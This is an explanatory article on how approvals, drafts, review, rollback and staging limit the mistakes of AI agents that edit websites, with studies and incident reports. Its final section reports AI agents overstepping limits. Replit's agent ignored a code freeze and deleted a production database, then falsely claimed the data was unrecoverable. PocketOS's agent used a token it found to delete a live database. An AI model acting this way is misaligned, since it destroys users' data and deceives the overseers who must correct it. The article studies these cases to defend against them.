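Some products leave the agent's permissions alone and require it to ask for approval before it acts. Whether it has to ask can depend on how a tool's developer labelled the tool. Site Agent, an add-on that lets editors change Drupal sites through an AI chat, revised its approval rules in version 1.0.4, released on 17 November 2026. According to TheDropTimes' *Site Agent Lets Drupal Editors Review AI-Proposed Website Changes* (2026), only tools labelled destructive now require approval every time. A tool that writes but isn't labelled destructive no longer triggers a prompt automatically if an administrator has pre-approved it.

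A developer could reasonably leave that label off a tool that replaces a description, since Drupal can keep the old revision. But suppose the shop's administrator pre-approved the tool months ago and has relied on the prompts that still appeared. Those prompts stop after the update, although nobody at the shop has changed a setting. The tool then saves the kettle's false returns period to wherever it normally saves changes, without a prompt.

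The update didn't change who may publish. Site Agent can save supported edits as drafts, and its standard workflow lets only users with the right permission publish. In a shop that has set up both, those drafts still can't go live until a permitted user publishes them. On a site where the agent's tools write to live pages, the prompt may have been the only check, so an administrator needs to test each tool that can write to the site after an update.

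Divi, a page builder for WordPress, similarly labels its AI agent's actions "Safe", "Moderate" or "Destructive", according to Elegant Themes' *Approvals and risk levels in the Divi AI Agent*. Writing text and most other everyday edits are "Moderate", and most of these run without an approval prompt. Like WPVibe's test of whether an edit can be undone, these labels don't distinguish a harmless new adjective from a wrong price.

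### Approving one exact version

Suppose a colleague in customer service opens the kettle draft, changes "14-day returns" to "30-day returns" and approves it. An hour later the agent mistakes a completed step for a failed one, retries it, and overwrites the correction with its original description. If the approval applies to the draft rather than to the version the colleague approved, it still stands, and the CMS publishes the 14-day text.

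An approval that names an exact version prevents this.

1. When the reviewer opens the draft, the system notes its revision.
2. The approval records that revision, the reviewer's name, and the live revision that the reviewer compared it with.
3. Any later write to the draft creates a new revision, and the approval lapses.
4. At publication, the software compares the approved revision with the current one, in the same indivisible step as the publishing itself.

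Sanity's optional condition on a draft's revision can do the last step if the program sends the revision the reviewer approved, not the newest one. GitHub applies the principle to its AI reviewer, Copilot. If someone changes a pull request after Copilot approves it, GitHub dismisses the approval, as it would a human reviewer's, and Copilot has to review it again.

The authorization record also has to exist outside the agent's memory. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* warns that an agent's "remembered approval" must not replace that record. An agent that remembers the owner saying "yes, publish those" last Tuesday might apply that approval to this week's descriptions.

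Cancelling approval after every edit creates extra work, because correcting a comma then requires a new review just as changing a price does. Showing the reviewer only what has changed since the approved version cuts that review to a few seconds. In a batch of 200 pages, approving each page separately also helps, because correcting one page then doesn't cancel the approval of the other 199.

### What review did on Wikipedia

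Wikipedia provides unusually good evidence on review before publication, though it concerns edits by people rather than AI. In *The Risks, Benefits, and Consequences of Prepublication Moderation*, Tran, Champion and colleagues (2022) studied FlaggedRevs, software that some language editions use to hold back edits from people they don't yet trust, mostly newcomers and people without accounts. On German Wikipedia, editors become trusted automatically after at least 300 edits, 30 of them with comments. Until then, their changes wait in a queue while readers see the last approved version. A volunteer can approve each change, undo it, or correct it and publish the result.

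The study covered 17 Wikipedias, from 12 months before each one turned on the system to 12 months after. Because the sites vary enormously in size, the team expressed each monthly count in standard deviations, a measure of how much that site's figure normally varied. It then fitted this model:

Y = β₀ + each site's own trend + β₁ × on + β₂ × on × time + error

Y is the monthly count, and "on" is 0 before FlaggedRevs began and 1 after. β₁ is the immediate jump at that point, and β₂ is any change in the slope afterwards. The table gives the values of β₁. A reverted edit is one that somebody later undid by restoring the earlier text.

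| Who made the edits | Reverted edits that readers could see | All reverted edits | All edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| People without accounts | −1.78 | −0.54 | −0.63 |
| Newly registered people, first edits | −1.76 | 0.02 | About 0 |
| Returning registered editors | −0.35 | −0.20 | −0.29 |
| Everyone | −1.27 | −0.40 | −0.32 |

In the first column, the drops for the two groups under review and for everyone together are far too large to be chance, but the drop for returning editors, whose work mostly skipped the queue, could be due to chance. So the system kept bad edits away from readers. The share of edits that ended in a revert hardly moved, so the system didn't noticeably change how often people made bad edits.

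The effect on contributors was small. People without accounts made fewer edits. Tran and colleagues say this result was not significant after correcting for multiple tests, but their reported p-value of 0.003 is below their corrected threshold of 0.00625. Before the new system, 67% of registered newcomers whose first edits never appeared came back to edit again, and the system reduced that rate by about 2%. The team estimated that its monthly analysis would usually detect an immediate jump of 0.4 standard deviations, so it could have missed smaller effects.

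For AI edits, the study's main limitation is that it counts an edit as bad only if somebody reverted it. A false date that the reviewer approves and nobody else notices counts as a good edit. Vandalism tends to be obvious, unlike the kettle's false returns period. The study is therefore strong evidence that a queue keeps out what reviewers reject, but weak evidence about how many errors they recognise.

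The result also depended on having enough reviewers. German Wikipedia had 19,994 people with review rights, and edits from people without accounts waited a median of two hours for review. Russian Wikipedia had 2,422, and the median wait was more than 13 days. On a shop's site where each page changes about once every 20 days, the live page has a 0.4% chance of changing during a two-hour wait and a 48% chance during a 13-day wait. Wikimedia stopped installing FlaggedRevs on more sites in 2017, partly because it took staff time to configure and maintain.

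An agent won't lose heart because its edits have to wait. The people whose willingness matters in the shop are the reviewers.

### How often reviewers reject AI-written code

Many programmers review AI's work on GitHub, where their decisions are public. *VeeReview* (2026) summarises a study by Abujadallah and colleagues in which developers rejected 46.41% of the fixes that agents proposed. Watanabe and colleagues found that developers merged most of Claude Code's pull requests, but nearly half only after a person had revised them, according to *Merged, Not Measured* (2026). *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) notes that developers still merged them less often than pull requests that the same people had written themselves for the same projects.

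Ehsani and colleagues annotated rejected pull requests and found that common causes included reviewers abandoning the request and duplication of other work, as well as failed tests (also summarised in *Reviewing Beyond the Change*). The 46% should therefore not be read as an error rate. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) concludes from a manual inspection of 717 cases that the outcome alone can't measure how well an agent performed. A project may reject a good change because of how it works, and some changes may succeed largely because a person repaired them.

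Finding the real reason a fix wasn't merged is slow. In *Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?*, Alam, Mondal and Roy (2026) spent about 100 hours sorting 326 unmerged fixes into 12 causes, or roughly 18 minutes per fix.

*Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026), which covers more than 33,000 agent pull requests, found higher merge rates for documentation than for bug fixes or performance improvements. Of these, documentation is the most like a product page. Agents may be better at documentation, but reviewers also have less help finding false statements in it because no test suite checks prose.

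Merging a change doesn't show that it was right. A more useful measure would be how often people later undo approved changes. Anthropic has published this trend for its Claude Code team. The Tech Portal reported that from June to September, the number of pull requests the team merged more than doubled, while the share it later reverted fell by over 40%. If merges exactly doubled and the share fell by exactly 40%, the team would have reverted 20% more changes. Readers can therefore see more errors even as the error rate falls, if the number of changes grows fast enough.

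### Approving out of habit

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its requests for permission to run a command or change a file, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* reported an earlier figure of 93%. These rates don't prove that users are careless, because most requests are probably harmless. But Anthropic suspects that users approve out of habit, and *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

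Its experiment is better evidence than the approval rate. An outside firm had 1,053 paid testers do coding tasks in an artificial environment. They knew they were being evaluated but not what the test measured. Partway through, the firm replaced one permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command, which it never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

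The testers had no code of their own at stake, which may have made them less careful than a shop owner would be. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was about to replace these requests with an automatic classifier, which blocked 89% of the same commands. And most people find a computer command harder to judge than a product description. So we can't use 13.6% to estimate how many false product descriptions a reviewer would catch. The fall within a session is more relevant, because reviewing drafts also means making many similar decisions in a row, and the right answer is usually yes.

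People object more often when they are asked to approve a larger decision. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of that gap may exist because plans contain more to disagree with, or because they are easy to change. Still, it suggests that people do read requests that contain a meaningful decision.

Frequent permission prompts also lead people to turn them off. Anthropic found that 62% of users had bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks bypassed.

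### 227 edits from one request

Saving AI edits as drafts spares reviewers repeated interruptions, but the edits awaiting a decision pile up. In *Content Agent*, Westvang and Melvær describe a team that had listed 111 articles needing updates in a spreadsheet. The team pasted the spreadsheet into Sanity's AI assistant, asked for the changes and got 227 edits staged for review. Another Sanity customer, a network of care companies, added Facebook links for hundreds of offices in one conversation, a job that had previously taken two full days.

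The edits appear in a panel where people can remove or adjust each one before moving it to a draft or a release. At one minute each, reading 227 edits takes nearly four hours. At five seconds each, it takes 19 minutes, but five seconds is enough to notice a missing paragraph and probably not enough to check a date. Westvang and Melvær don't report how long the team spent or how many edits it rejected.

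The care company's job was easier to review because a link either leads to the right office's page or doesn't, and a program can test much of that. Updating the topics of 111 articles requires judgement in every edit. Both jobs save a similar amount of writing time, but the second leaves far more for a person to review.

### Estimating how many errors get through

A simple formula shows how the stages combine:

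errors published = n × p × (1 − v) × (1 − r)

Here n is the number of edits and p is the share that contain an error. Validation catches a share v of those errors, and reviewers catch a share r of the rest. Suppose the agent makes 200 edits and 5% are wrong, which is 10 errors. If validation catches 40%, six remain. If reviewers catch 70% of those, 1.8 errors reach customers on average, compared with 10 if there were no checks.

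These inputs are invented, and the result depends heavily on r. If reviewers caught only 13.6% of errors, as in Anthropic's experiment, 5.2 errors would get through.

#### Why the two checks overlap

The formula works only if r is measured on the errors that remain after validation. People often measure it on all errors instead, which usually makes it too high. Suppose four of the ten errors are empty fields and broken links, and six are false facts. A reviewer reading the unvalidated drafts might catch all of the first four and three of the false facts, or 70%. But validation removes those same four before review. The reviewer then catches three of the remaining six, so three errors go live instead of the 1.8 expected at 70%.

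Anthropic's data contains an example of this overlap. Its classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands and missed 116. By the published counts, the testers refused 137 of the blocked commands (15%) but only 6 of the missed ones (5%). If the two checks had been independent, the testers would have refused about 16 of the 116. The commands the classifier missed were evidently harder for people to catch too.

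Validation can also lower r directly. A reviewer who sees "All checks passed" beside the kettle draft may assume that the program compared the returns period with the shop's policy. A list of what the program did and didn't check, such as "links and alt text checked; returns period not checked", would direct the reviewer's attention to the returns period.

#### Why reviewers catch less as the batch grows

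r is fixed in the formula, but a reviewer with one hour can spend three minutes on each of 20 drafts and only 18 seconds on each of 200. Suppose r is 70% at three minutes per draft and 20% at 18 seconds, with the other figures unchanged.

| Drafts reviewed in one hour | Time for each | r | Errors published |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3 minutes | 70% | 0.18 |
| 200 | 18 seconds | 20% | 4.8 |

Ten times as many drafts would produce about 27 times as many published errors. The two values of r are guesses, but the direction of the change between them fits the decline in Anthropic's experiment. Because published errors would grow faster than drafts, the number of drafts an agent can write in an afternoon is a poor guide to how many the shop should allow.

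### Helping reviewers catch more

#### Reading the risky pages and sampling the rest

A team can focus its review on the edits that could do the most harm. For the kettle job, a program could pick out every description that contains a price, a number of days or a safety instruction, which would include the kettle's. If that left 40 of the 200 descriptions, a reviewer could spend five times as long on each in the same total time.

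The reviewer can then read a random sample of the others. If someone reads a fraction f of the pages and m of them share an error, the chance that the sample includes at least one is roughly

1 − (1 − f)^m.

A 10% sample has a 10% chance of including an error that appears on one page and a 65% chance of including one that appears on ten. If the agent has repeated the error on every page, the sample is certain to include it. Sampling is therefore a good way to catch repeated misunderstandings, but it often misses one-off slips. It also requires the shop to stop the whole batch when the sample reveals a problem, not just correct the sampled pages.

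Software companies have started sorting by risk, though the published evidence that it reduces errors is thin. Claude Ship approves routine changes and sends others to a person. Anthropic's share of reverted changes fell, which is encouraging, but the team's models and its AI reviewer may have improved in the same months. Anthropic advises teams to start in a mode where the approver only observes, which would let them compare its decisions with a person's before relying on them. In October, GitHub extended a similar system for sorting permission requests across Copilot's tools. Thomas reports in *GitHub Copilot généralise les autorisations assistées dans ses outils de développement* that a language model lets clearly safe actions go ahead and leaves the rest for a person.

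Anthropic compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with its classifier. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

#### Smaller batches and fewer interruptions

Smaller batches give the reviewer a natural place to stop. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* found that unmerged pull requests tended to be larger and to touch more files than merged ones. This supports small batches only indirectly, because large changes are often attempts at harder tasks, and nobody measured whether reviewers found more errors in the small ones. The decline over a session in Anthropic's experiment is a better argument, but it implies that ten batches of 20 in one sitting would help very little, so the shop would have to spread them over several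 days or several people.

GitHub has introduced limits on how many pull requests contributors can open, as well as stacked pull requests, which divide a large change into a series of small ones that build on each other. GitHub's *Stacked pull requests are now in public preview* appears alongside a notice about maintainers with overflowing review queues. A limit on waiting drafts would also suit a CMS. If the agent had to stop after 20 drafts until someone dealt with them, it could not keep producing drafts faster than the reviewer handled them.

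It also helps to ask reviewers for one decision on the finished work instead of permission for each step. An Adobe team keeps prices and promotions accurate on the company's website in more than 90 countries and 30 languages. Anthropic reports that the team's agent builds and verifies the pages without stopping for approval of each action, and engineers then review the finished pull requests. This is a rare published example of the arrangement being used on live prices, but Anthropic gives no figures on errors.

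#### Clearer comparisons of old and new text

Reviewers who have to search for changes have less time to judge them. Site Agent 1.0.4 highlights the changed words in its previews. When editors compare revisions, it also shows edits inside nested blocks of content, where earlier versions showed only that the field pointing to the block had changed. These are sensible improvements, but TheDropTimes reports no measurements of whether they help reviewers catch more errors.

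Highlighting helps most when an edit is small. The agent has rewritten the kettle's whole description, so all of it would be highlighted and "14-day returns" would not stand out. Placing the shop's returns policy beside the description would help more, because the reviewer could see the contradiction without having memorized the policy.

The choice of old text for the comparison also matters. If the system compares the draft with revision 17, which the agent copied to make the draft, the price field shows no change. Comparing the draft with the live page shows a price drop from £45 to £40, which a reviewer is likely to question in a job that was only about shortening descriptions.

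#### A second reader

In GitHub's tests of AI reviewers on 219 proposed code changes, two models from different companies together caught 66.2% of critical bugs, while the best arrangement using a single model caught 61.3%, according to Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (2026). Two independent reviewers who each caught 61.3% would together catch 85%. The comparison isn't exact, because the two models had to share the same $3 budget per review that the single model had to itself. Even so, the gain of five percentage points suggests that the two models missed many of the same bugs.

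How the system combines the reviewers' findings also affects which errors it reports. GitHub's cheapest setting uses four AI reviewers and publishes a warning only when enough of them agree, so it can discard an error that only one of them noticed. The more expensive settings pass the findings to another reviewer, which can open other files to check them. The median cost per review was $0.19 for the cheapest setting and $7.90 for the most thorough, or $38 and $1,580 for 200 reviews. Product descriptions are shorter than most code changes and should cost less to review.

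If the shop sent the kettle draft to a person whenever any reader objected, it would get more false alarms than with voting, but the person could check each one against the policy in a moment.

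## What a draft does not hold back, and what can be undone

A draft holds back only changes to its own contents. The kettle draft contains a description, a price and a reference to a photograph, but the photograph's file is in the shop's media library, which every page shares. When the agent deletes another image from the library because it looks unused, the image disappears at once from the page that shows it, even though all 200 descriptions are still waiting for review. Discarding the drafts doesn't restore the image.

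### Changes outside the draft

Changes to categories and site-wide settings also take effect without a draft. Plugins, which are add-on programs, can change how an entire site works, and *WordPress.com Changelog* (2026) announced in June that the service's AI assistant can manage them. An agent that switches off the plugin that runs the checkout stops sales on every product page without editing any of them.

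Emails and payments take effect outside the shop. The CMS can keep a draft of an email, but once the agent sends it, there is no working copy to discard.

Saving a draft can also trigger actions in other programs. Many CMSs can notify other programs whenever somebody saves a document, and a shop might use this to order translations of new text. If whoever set this up forgot to exclude drafts, saving the kettle draft sends "14-day returns" to a translator. Customers don't see the draft, but the shop pays to translate text that nobody has approved.

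A staging copy of the whole site includes things a draft doesn't, such as settings and categories. But if the copy uses the shop's real email account, a test can still email real customers. The copy needs a test account for every outside service it can reach.

### The Wbcom Designs image deletion

On 29 November 2026, an agent publishing blog posts for Wbcom Designs, a company that works on clients' WordPress sites, called one of the company's own tools with its default settings. The tool deleted ten posts' old featured images, the main pictures that WordPress attaches to posts. Those posts also used the same files as banners in their text, so the text now pointed to missing pictures.

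Dubey (2026) writes in *AI Agents on Client Sites* that the ten posts "went live-ready with broken pictures". This could mean that the posts were already public or only ready to publish, so the case is evidence that a default setting damaged content, but not that readers saw the damage.

Dubey blames the default, not the agent's judgement. A person who approved a plan to "replace the featured image" would have unknowingly approved the deletion too, because the plan wouldn't have mentioned it. Wbcom now wants its tools to preview changes, refuse when unsure and never delete by default.

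In the kettle job, the agent also deletes a file that other content still needs. Drafts wouldn't have protected the images in either case. Anyone who previewed the Wbcom posts could have noticed the gaps, because the damage was in the posts the agent was working on, but the shop's missing picture is on a page outside the job.

A safer deletion tool would search for the file in the text of every page as well as in the image fields. It would have to search drafts too, because a colleague's unpublished page may use the file.

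### How "Cordon" delays outside effects

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that sits between an agent and its tools. The system separates what the agent has learned, what it has changed, and what it tries to send out.

| Kind of object | Example from the shop | Before the check | If the check fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result: anything the agent reads or derives | The returns policy and a summary of it | Cordon records what later work depends on it | The record stays for an audit |
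| Local change: a write or deletion that Cordon can reverse | A new description or a deleted image | Cordon applies it to a private copy | Cordon discards it |
| Outside effect: an action that other people or services can see | An email to subscribers | It waits in an outbox | Cordon cancels it |

The image deletion counts as a local change only if the agent makes it through Cordon. A job then has three stages.

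1. Prepare. The agent works as usual and sees its own changes, but they exist only in the private copy. Each entry in the outbox includes the destination, the content, the results it came from and whether anyone has authorized it.
2. Validate. Cordon checks the whole job against the user's request, the agent's permissions and the site's rules.
3. Commit or abort. If the job passes, Cordon makes the local changes real and releases the approved messages. Otherwise, it discards the changes and cancels whatever is still in the outbox.

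Checking the whole job can reveal problems that no single step shows. In the paper's main example, an agent investigating a fault reads a log that contains a secret key, summarizes the log and prepares a message to colleagues. Each step is normal on its own, but the message is based on the log with the key in it. Cordon can detect this because it has recorded that connection.

#### Test results

Chen and colleagues built 45 risky tasks by combining five kinds of risk with nine kinds of existing defence, such as permission rules and output filters. With no defence, the agent completed the harmful action in all 45. Imitations of the existing defences stopped 14, missed 26 and detected five only after the harm. Cordon stopped all 45. Since the tasks were designed around harms that develop over several steps, the result shows that Cordon works on harms of that kind. It isn't an estimate of how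 many accidents Cordon would prevent on a real site.

One task involved a clean-up command that deleted many files from a folder where the agent was allowed to work. Cordon discarded the pending deletions because there were more than its limit allowed. The kettle agent deletes only one image, and any sensible limit would allow that, so the shop would still need a rule about files in use.

For local changes, the team also ran 15 trials in which an agent took a bad step, the system rolled it back, and a test checked whether work could continue. Cordon passed all 15, with a median rollback time of about 4 milliseconds. Two ordinary restore commands in Git, the most common version-control software, passed none because they left behind new files that Git wasn't tracking. With a clean-up command added, they passed 12, and the other three failed because of changed file permissions.

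The delay depends mostly on approvals. When someone approved every flagged action, the average task took 31.35 seconds, compared with 25.55 without Cordon. When the system rejected flagged actions, the average was 23.64 seconds, partly because the agent stopped earlier. These times come from the risky tasks, so they are a poor guide to ordinary ones. On two standard sets of harmless tasks, the agent did about as well with Cordon as without it.

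Cordon can't delay an action that bypasses it, such as one taken by an unsupported plugin. After it releases an email, it can only record what happened and help someone make amends.

#### Sending the same message twice

Holding messages back creates another risk when they are released. Suppose the shop's system tries to send an email to 5,000 subscribers, but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. The system has no record of whether the email went out. If it tries again, every subscriber may get the email twice.

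*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested automatic retries after a lost confirmation, using payments, messages and other business tasks. The retries duplicated the effect in 53% of trials. The main test used two small, older models, but a better model would have no more information about whether the first attempt worked, because the confirmation is lost in the network.

The usual remedy is an idempotency key, a unique label that stays the same when the system repeats a request, so the receiving service can recognize the repeat and ignore it. In the test, the three services that checked the keys produced no duplicates, but many of the others ignored the keys, so duplicates fell only to 45% overall. A shop therefore has to find out whether its email and payment providers honour the keys. If they don't, checking whether the first attempt succeeded is safer than sending again. Cordon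 likewise resends a request only if it has evidence that the first attempt failed.

### What makes an action reversible

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for restoring something exactly. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full. Whoever is responsible for the change must be able to restore that state alone. No outsider can have seen, received or acted on the change. The paper then divides agents' actions into five classes (the examples here are from the shop).

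| Class | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing changes | Reading the returns policy |
| Restorable | All three conditions hold | Editing a draft with a saved earlier version |
| Compensable | A further step reaches an acceptable result at a known cost | Charging a customer twice, if a refund settles the matter |
| Hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Removing a colleague's access to the CMS |
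| Irreversible | Nothing can recall the effect or make up for it | Emailing the wrong price to subscribers |

By this standard, the same new description is restorable in a draft and irreversible on a live page that customers have read.

Waghmare and Sufi applied the classes to 536 tools that agents can call through MCP. They provisionally labelled 115 of the 203 tools that change anything as irreversible. When one of the researchers reviewed a sample with help from an AI, the new rating matched the old one in only 75 of 148 cases and was more severe in 67. The exact share is uncertain, but an agent with a typical set of tools can clearly do many things that no draft or backup would reverse.

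#### WordPress.com's trash

Even within one CMS, whether a deletion can be undone depends on what was deleted. According to The Next Web, when WordPress.com gave agents write access in March, any posts, pages, comments and media they deleted went to a trash folder for 30 days. Categories and tags have no trash folder, so deleting one is permanent, and the agent had to give an extra warning first.

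On those terms, the shop could recover its image if someone noticed within 30 days that it was missing, but an image missing from a rarely visited page could easily go unnoticed for longer. Deleting a category is harder to undo, because creating a new one with the same name doesn't put the products back into it. If the agent saved a list of the products first, someone could put them back in about an hour. Without the list, the grouping could be lost permanently.

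Just before it acts, every tool in *CoAgent* (2026) saves whatever it would need to undo the action. For example, a tool that deletes a database first copies the structure and all the rows. The copies last only until the agent's session finishes successfully, so they wouldn't help with a mistake someone finds a month later. External emails and payments "admit no reverse at any cost", and the system holds them until the agents ahead in the queue have finished.

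#### When a rollback erases later work

Restoring an old version can also cause a lost update. Suppose the agent writes its description straight to the live kettle page, and a colleague then raises the price from £40 to £45. The next day, someone notices that the description gives a false returns period and restores the version from before the agent's edit. This corrects the returns period but also changes the price back to £40.

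Waghmare and Sufi tested ways to undo an agent's edits to text files. Restoring the whole file erased the later work in all eight tests where someone had edited the file after the agent. A three-way merge removed the agent's edit and kept the later one in the four tests where the two edits were in separate paragraphs. When both edits were on the same line, the merge made no change and left the decision to a person. A CMS that restores whole pages should therefore at least show what else would change.

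An undo button can also make users think it reverses more than it does. Rewinding a chat can always remove messages from the agent's working context, according to *Revisable by Design* (2026), but it may leave changes to the outside world in place. *Task-State Governance* (2026) proposes a rollback screen that previews which steps it would restore and marks those it can't reverse. For the kettle job, such a screen would list the 200 descriptions as restorable and the email to subscribers as already sent.

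#### How rare rollback is in research on agents

*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys work on agents that keep information from one task to the next. Only 27 of the 435 coded works had any mechanism for rolling back decisions based on that information, while 269 dealt with retrieving it. None of the 435 reported how often recovery from corrupted information succeeded or what resources it took.

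The team calls these counts scoping estimates, not a census. It searched specifically for work on rollback and related subjects, so the low count isn't just due to looking elsewhere. But most of the works concern agents' memories, not websites, and CMSs have kept old versions of pages for years. The lack of measurements is more relevant, because it leaves a team that relies on undoing an agent's mistakes with little published evidence on how well that works. Such a team needs to practise a restoration before it depends on one.

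### Publishing first and undoing mistakes

Some teams let an agent publish small edits immediately and restore the old text if something goes wrong. Carlynn Espinoza describes one such setup in a guide that Sanity published in May 2026. She runs a marketing agency whose website includes an interactive demo. Every night at 3 a.m., a program collects records of what visitors did in the demo. An AI model looks for places where they got stuck and proposes changes, which the system sorts into three tiers.

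| Tier | Type of change | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| A | Headlines, subheadings and button labels | Up to ten a day go live without approval |
| B | How the demonstration's AI assistant responds | A person approves, refines or declines the change, and can revert an approved one for 30 minutes |
| C | New features that need code | The system opens a ticket for a person to build it |

A switch in the CMS stops the system from applying or proposing anything more, but it doesn't reverse earlier edits. The system also avoids repeating a suggestion within 14 days, so people don't start ignoring its messages.

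The daily limit restricts how many bad changes can go live in one night, but if nobody checks for a week, up to 70 unreviewed changes could be live. Restoring a version from early in the week would also remove the good changes made since. Another weakness is that the tiers sort changes by where the text appears, not by what it claims. "Try the demo" and "Free returns for 14 days" could both be headlines, but only the second is a promise to customers.

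Espinoza writes that the page improves "meaningfully faster" than when people watched recordings of visits and edited it by hand, but gives no figures. Espinoza also compares the system only with manual work, not with an AI whose edits wait in drafts. Much of the gain may come from having a program read the records every night, which it could do just as fast if someone approved its ten headlines each morning.

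#### Comparing the delay with the harm

A rough formula shows what the choice depends on. For an average edit, publishing first is better if

(1 − p) × b × D + c > p × r × h × T.

The left side is the loss from using a draft, where p is the share of edits that are wrong, b is the benefit per hour of having a good edit live, D is the hours that review delays it, and c is the effort the review takes. The right side is the harm that review prevents. Reviewers catch a share r of the wrong edits, each of which would otherwise do harm h per hour for the T hours until someone notices and restores the page.

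Suppose 5% of edits are wrong, reviewers catch 70% of those, and the only drawback of review is a two-day delay. If people would also notice a live mistake within two days, publishing first is better unless a wrong edit does more than about 27 times as much harm per hour as a good one does good. A clumsy headline probably doesn't do that much harm, but a wrong price might. If mistakes stay up for 30 days, the threshold falls to about 1.8 times. The case for publishing first therefore depends on detecting mistakes quickly, and the silent errors that language models tend to make are the hardest to detect quickly.

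#### What rollback cannot recall

Harm often continues after someone restores the page, and the formula leaves this out. A customer who read "14-day returns" may keep an unwanted kettle on day 20, believing it is too late to send it back. The shop can correct the page in seconds, but it usually doesn't know who read the wrong version.

Other programs may also have copied the mistake. If a comparison site reads the kettle's price once an hour, it has a one in six chance of picking up a wrong price that is live for ten minutes. It would then show that price for another hour. A search engine can keep showing the wrong description until it next visits the page, and the shop doesn't control when that happens.

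Version history can restore a price, but a person has to decide what to do about orders already placed. If ten customers bought the kettle at £40 before the shop restored the price to £45, the shop can accept the £50 loss or try to cancel the orders and annoy those customers.

### When each approach is the better choice

Publishing first suits small wording changes that make no factual claim, on pages where someone will look at the result soon and no other program copies the text. The agency's button labels are a good example. Publishing first also suits urgent corrections. If the false returns period is already live, waiting for review prolongs the harm, so the shop should restore the right number immediately and review the rest of the description later.

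Drafts are better for prices, return periods, safety instructions and anything else that customers or other programs act on. They are also better for large jobs, where one misunderstanding can affect every page. The shop can combine the two approaches by publishing five reviewed descriptions, waiting a day for complaints, and then releasing the rest.

Drafts and version history are not enough for deleting shared images, removing categories or changing plugins, because a page's draft doesn't contain these changes and its version history may not reverse them. They need a person's approval and a saved copy before the agent acts. Guidance from the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, and Amazon's cloud business recommends a similar division. According to Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* (2026), low-impact actions can run unattended when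 the system's confidence is high, but high-impact actions always go to a person. The guidance also recommends keeping backups where the agent's credentials can't reach them, since an agent that can delete the shop's images by mistake could also delete the copies.

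## Incidents with and without separation between draft and live

There are few published accounts of AI errors being caught in draft. A team that corrects an error such as "14-day returns" before publication has no outage to explain or customers to apologise to, so it has little reason to write about it. The study of held-back edits on Wikipedia is better evidence than any single story, but it covers edits made by people, not AI.

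The clearest example with an AI comes from *5 errors in 7 replies our agent wrote about itself*, by a developer or team writing as rulestack. They had an independent reviewer read seven replies that an agent had drafted about its own system, and the reviewer found five errors. Because the replies were only text, holding them back fully contained the errors. Seven replies are too few to estimate an error rate, and the article probably wouldn't have been written if the reviewer had found nothing wrong.

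Other teams have added a holding area as a precaution. IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* (2026) describes a cleaning company whose agent reads job forms and decides whether each one updates an existing record or needs a new one. A wrong choice could overwrite a good record and change what somebody gets paid, so the company's consultant had a second agent collect new records in a temporary space. This is sensible, but there is no documented case of it catching an error.

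The failures are much better documented. Most involve databases, which are live content for an app just as published pages are for a shop's site.

### Replit, July 2025

Replit's AI agent builds apps from chat instructions. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, had spent nine days building an app with it. According to SaaStr's account, Lemkin had declared a code freeze and given eleven warnings in capital letters. The agent kept making changes. When some database queries came back empty, it ran commands on the production database that deleted the records of 1,206 executives and about 1,200 companies.

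Lemkin's team had assumed that the preview had its own database, but the version under construction used the same database as the live one, so nothing separated the two.

The agent then told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that nobody could restore it. This was false. Replit's checkpoints, which are saved copies of earlier states, still contained the data, and Lemkin got it back. SaaStr calls the agent's statement a lie, while Replit's spokesperson told IT Brew that the agent had hallucinated. Either way, Lemkin could have given up on data that still existed. After an accident like this, the provider's documentation and support staff are more reliable sources on what can be recovered than the agent that caused it.

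Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" in a post reproduced in Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company's Live Database*. Masad said the company had started giving apps separate development and production databases. The change was first released in beta, according to Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*.

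According to Replit's current documentation, the agent can't modify the live database and reads it only through a read-only copy. That rule would have stopped the July deletion, because it doesn't depend on the agent obeying a code freeze. When the user publishes, Replit still applies some of the agent's changes to the live database, such as adding or removing a column. It first flags anything that could remove data, offers a test on a copy and asks for approval.

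Users can still lose data if they approve a change too quickly. If the agent renames the "price" column and the user doesn't confirm that this is a rename, Replit drops the data in the old column. Replit also took a while to extend the separation to every app. Under its older system, a copied app shared the original's database, and Replit didn't shut down those shared databases until June 2026.

Separation keeps good data out of production as well as bad. In a Replit forum thread, *The Replit Agent can't remember the database architecture*, an agent admitted it had confidently given a user wrong advice about which database was which. A program had been writing to the development database the whole time, so none of its data would go live when the user published, though the user apparently wanted it to.

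### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software for car rental businesses. Its agent was working on a routine problem in a staging environment when it found a mismatched credential. According to Mondaq's *The AI Didn't Go Rogue. Guardrails Were Never There*, the agent decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume, and it found a token (a kind of password for programs) in an unrelated file. It deleted the live database with one command to Railway, the company's hosting provider. AI Incident Database's *Railway API* dates the deletion to 24 April.

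PocketOS had a staging environment, and the agent was supposed to be working in it. But the token gave access to everything in the company's Railway account, including production.

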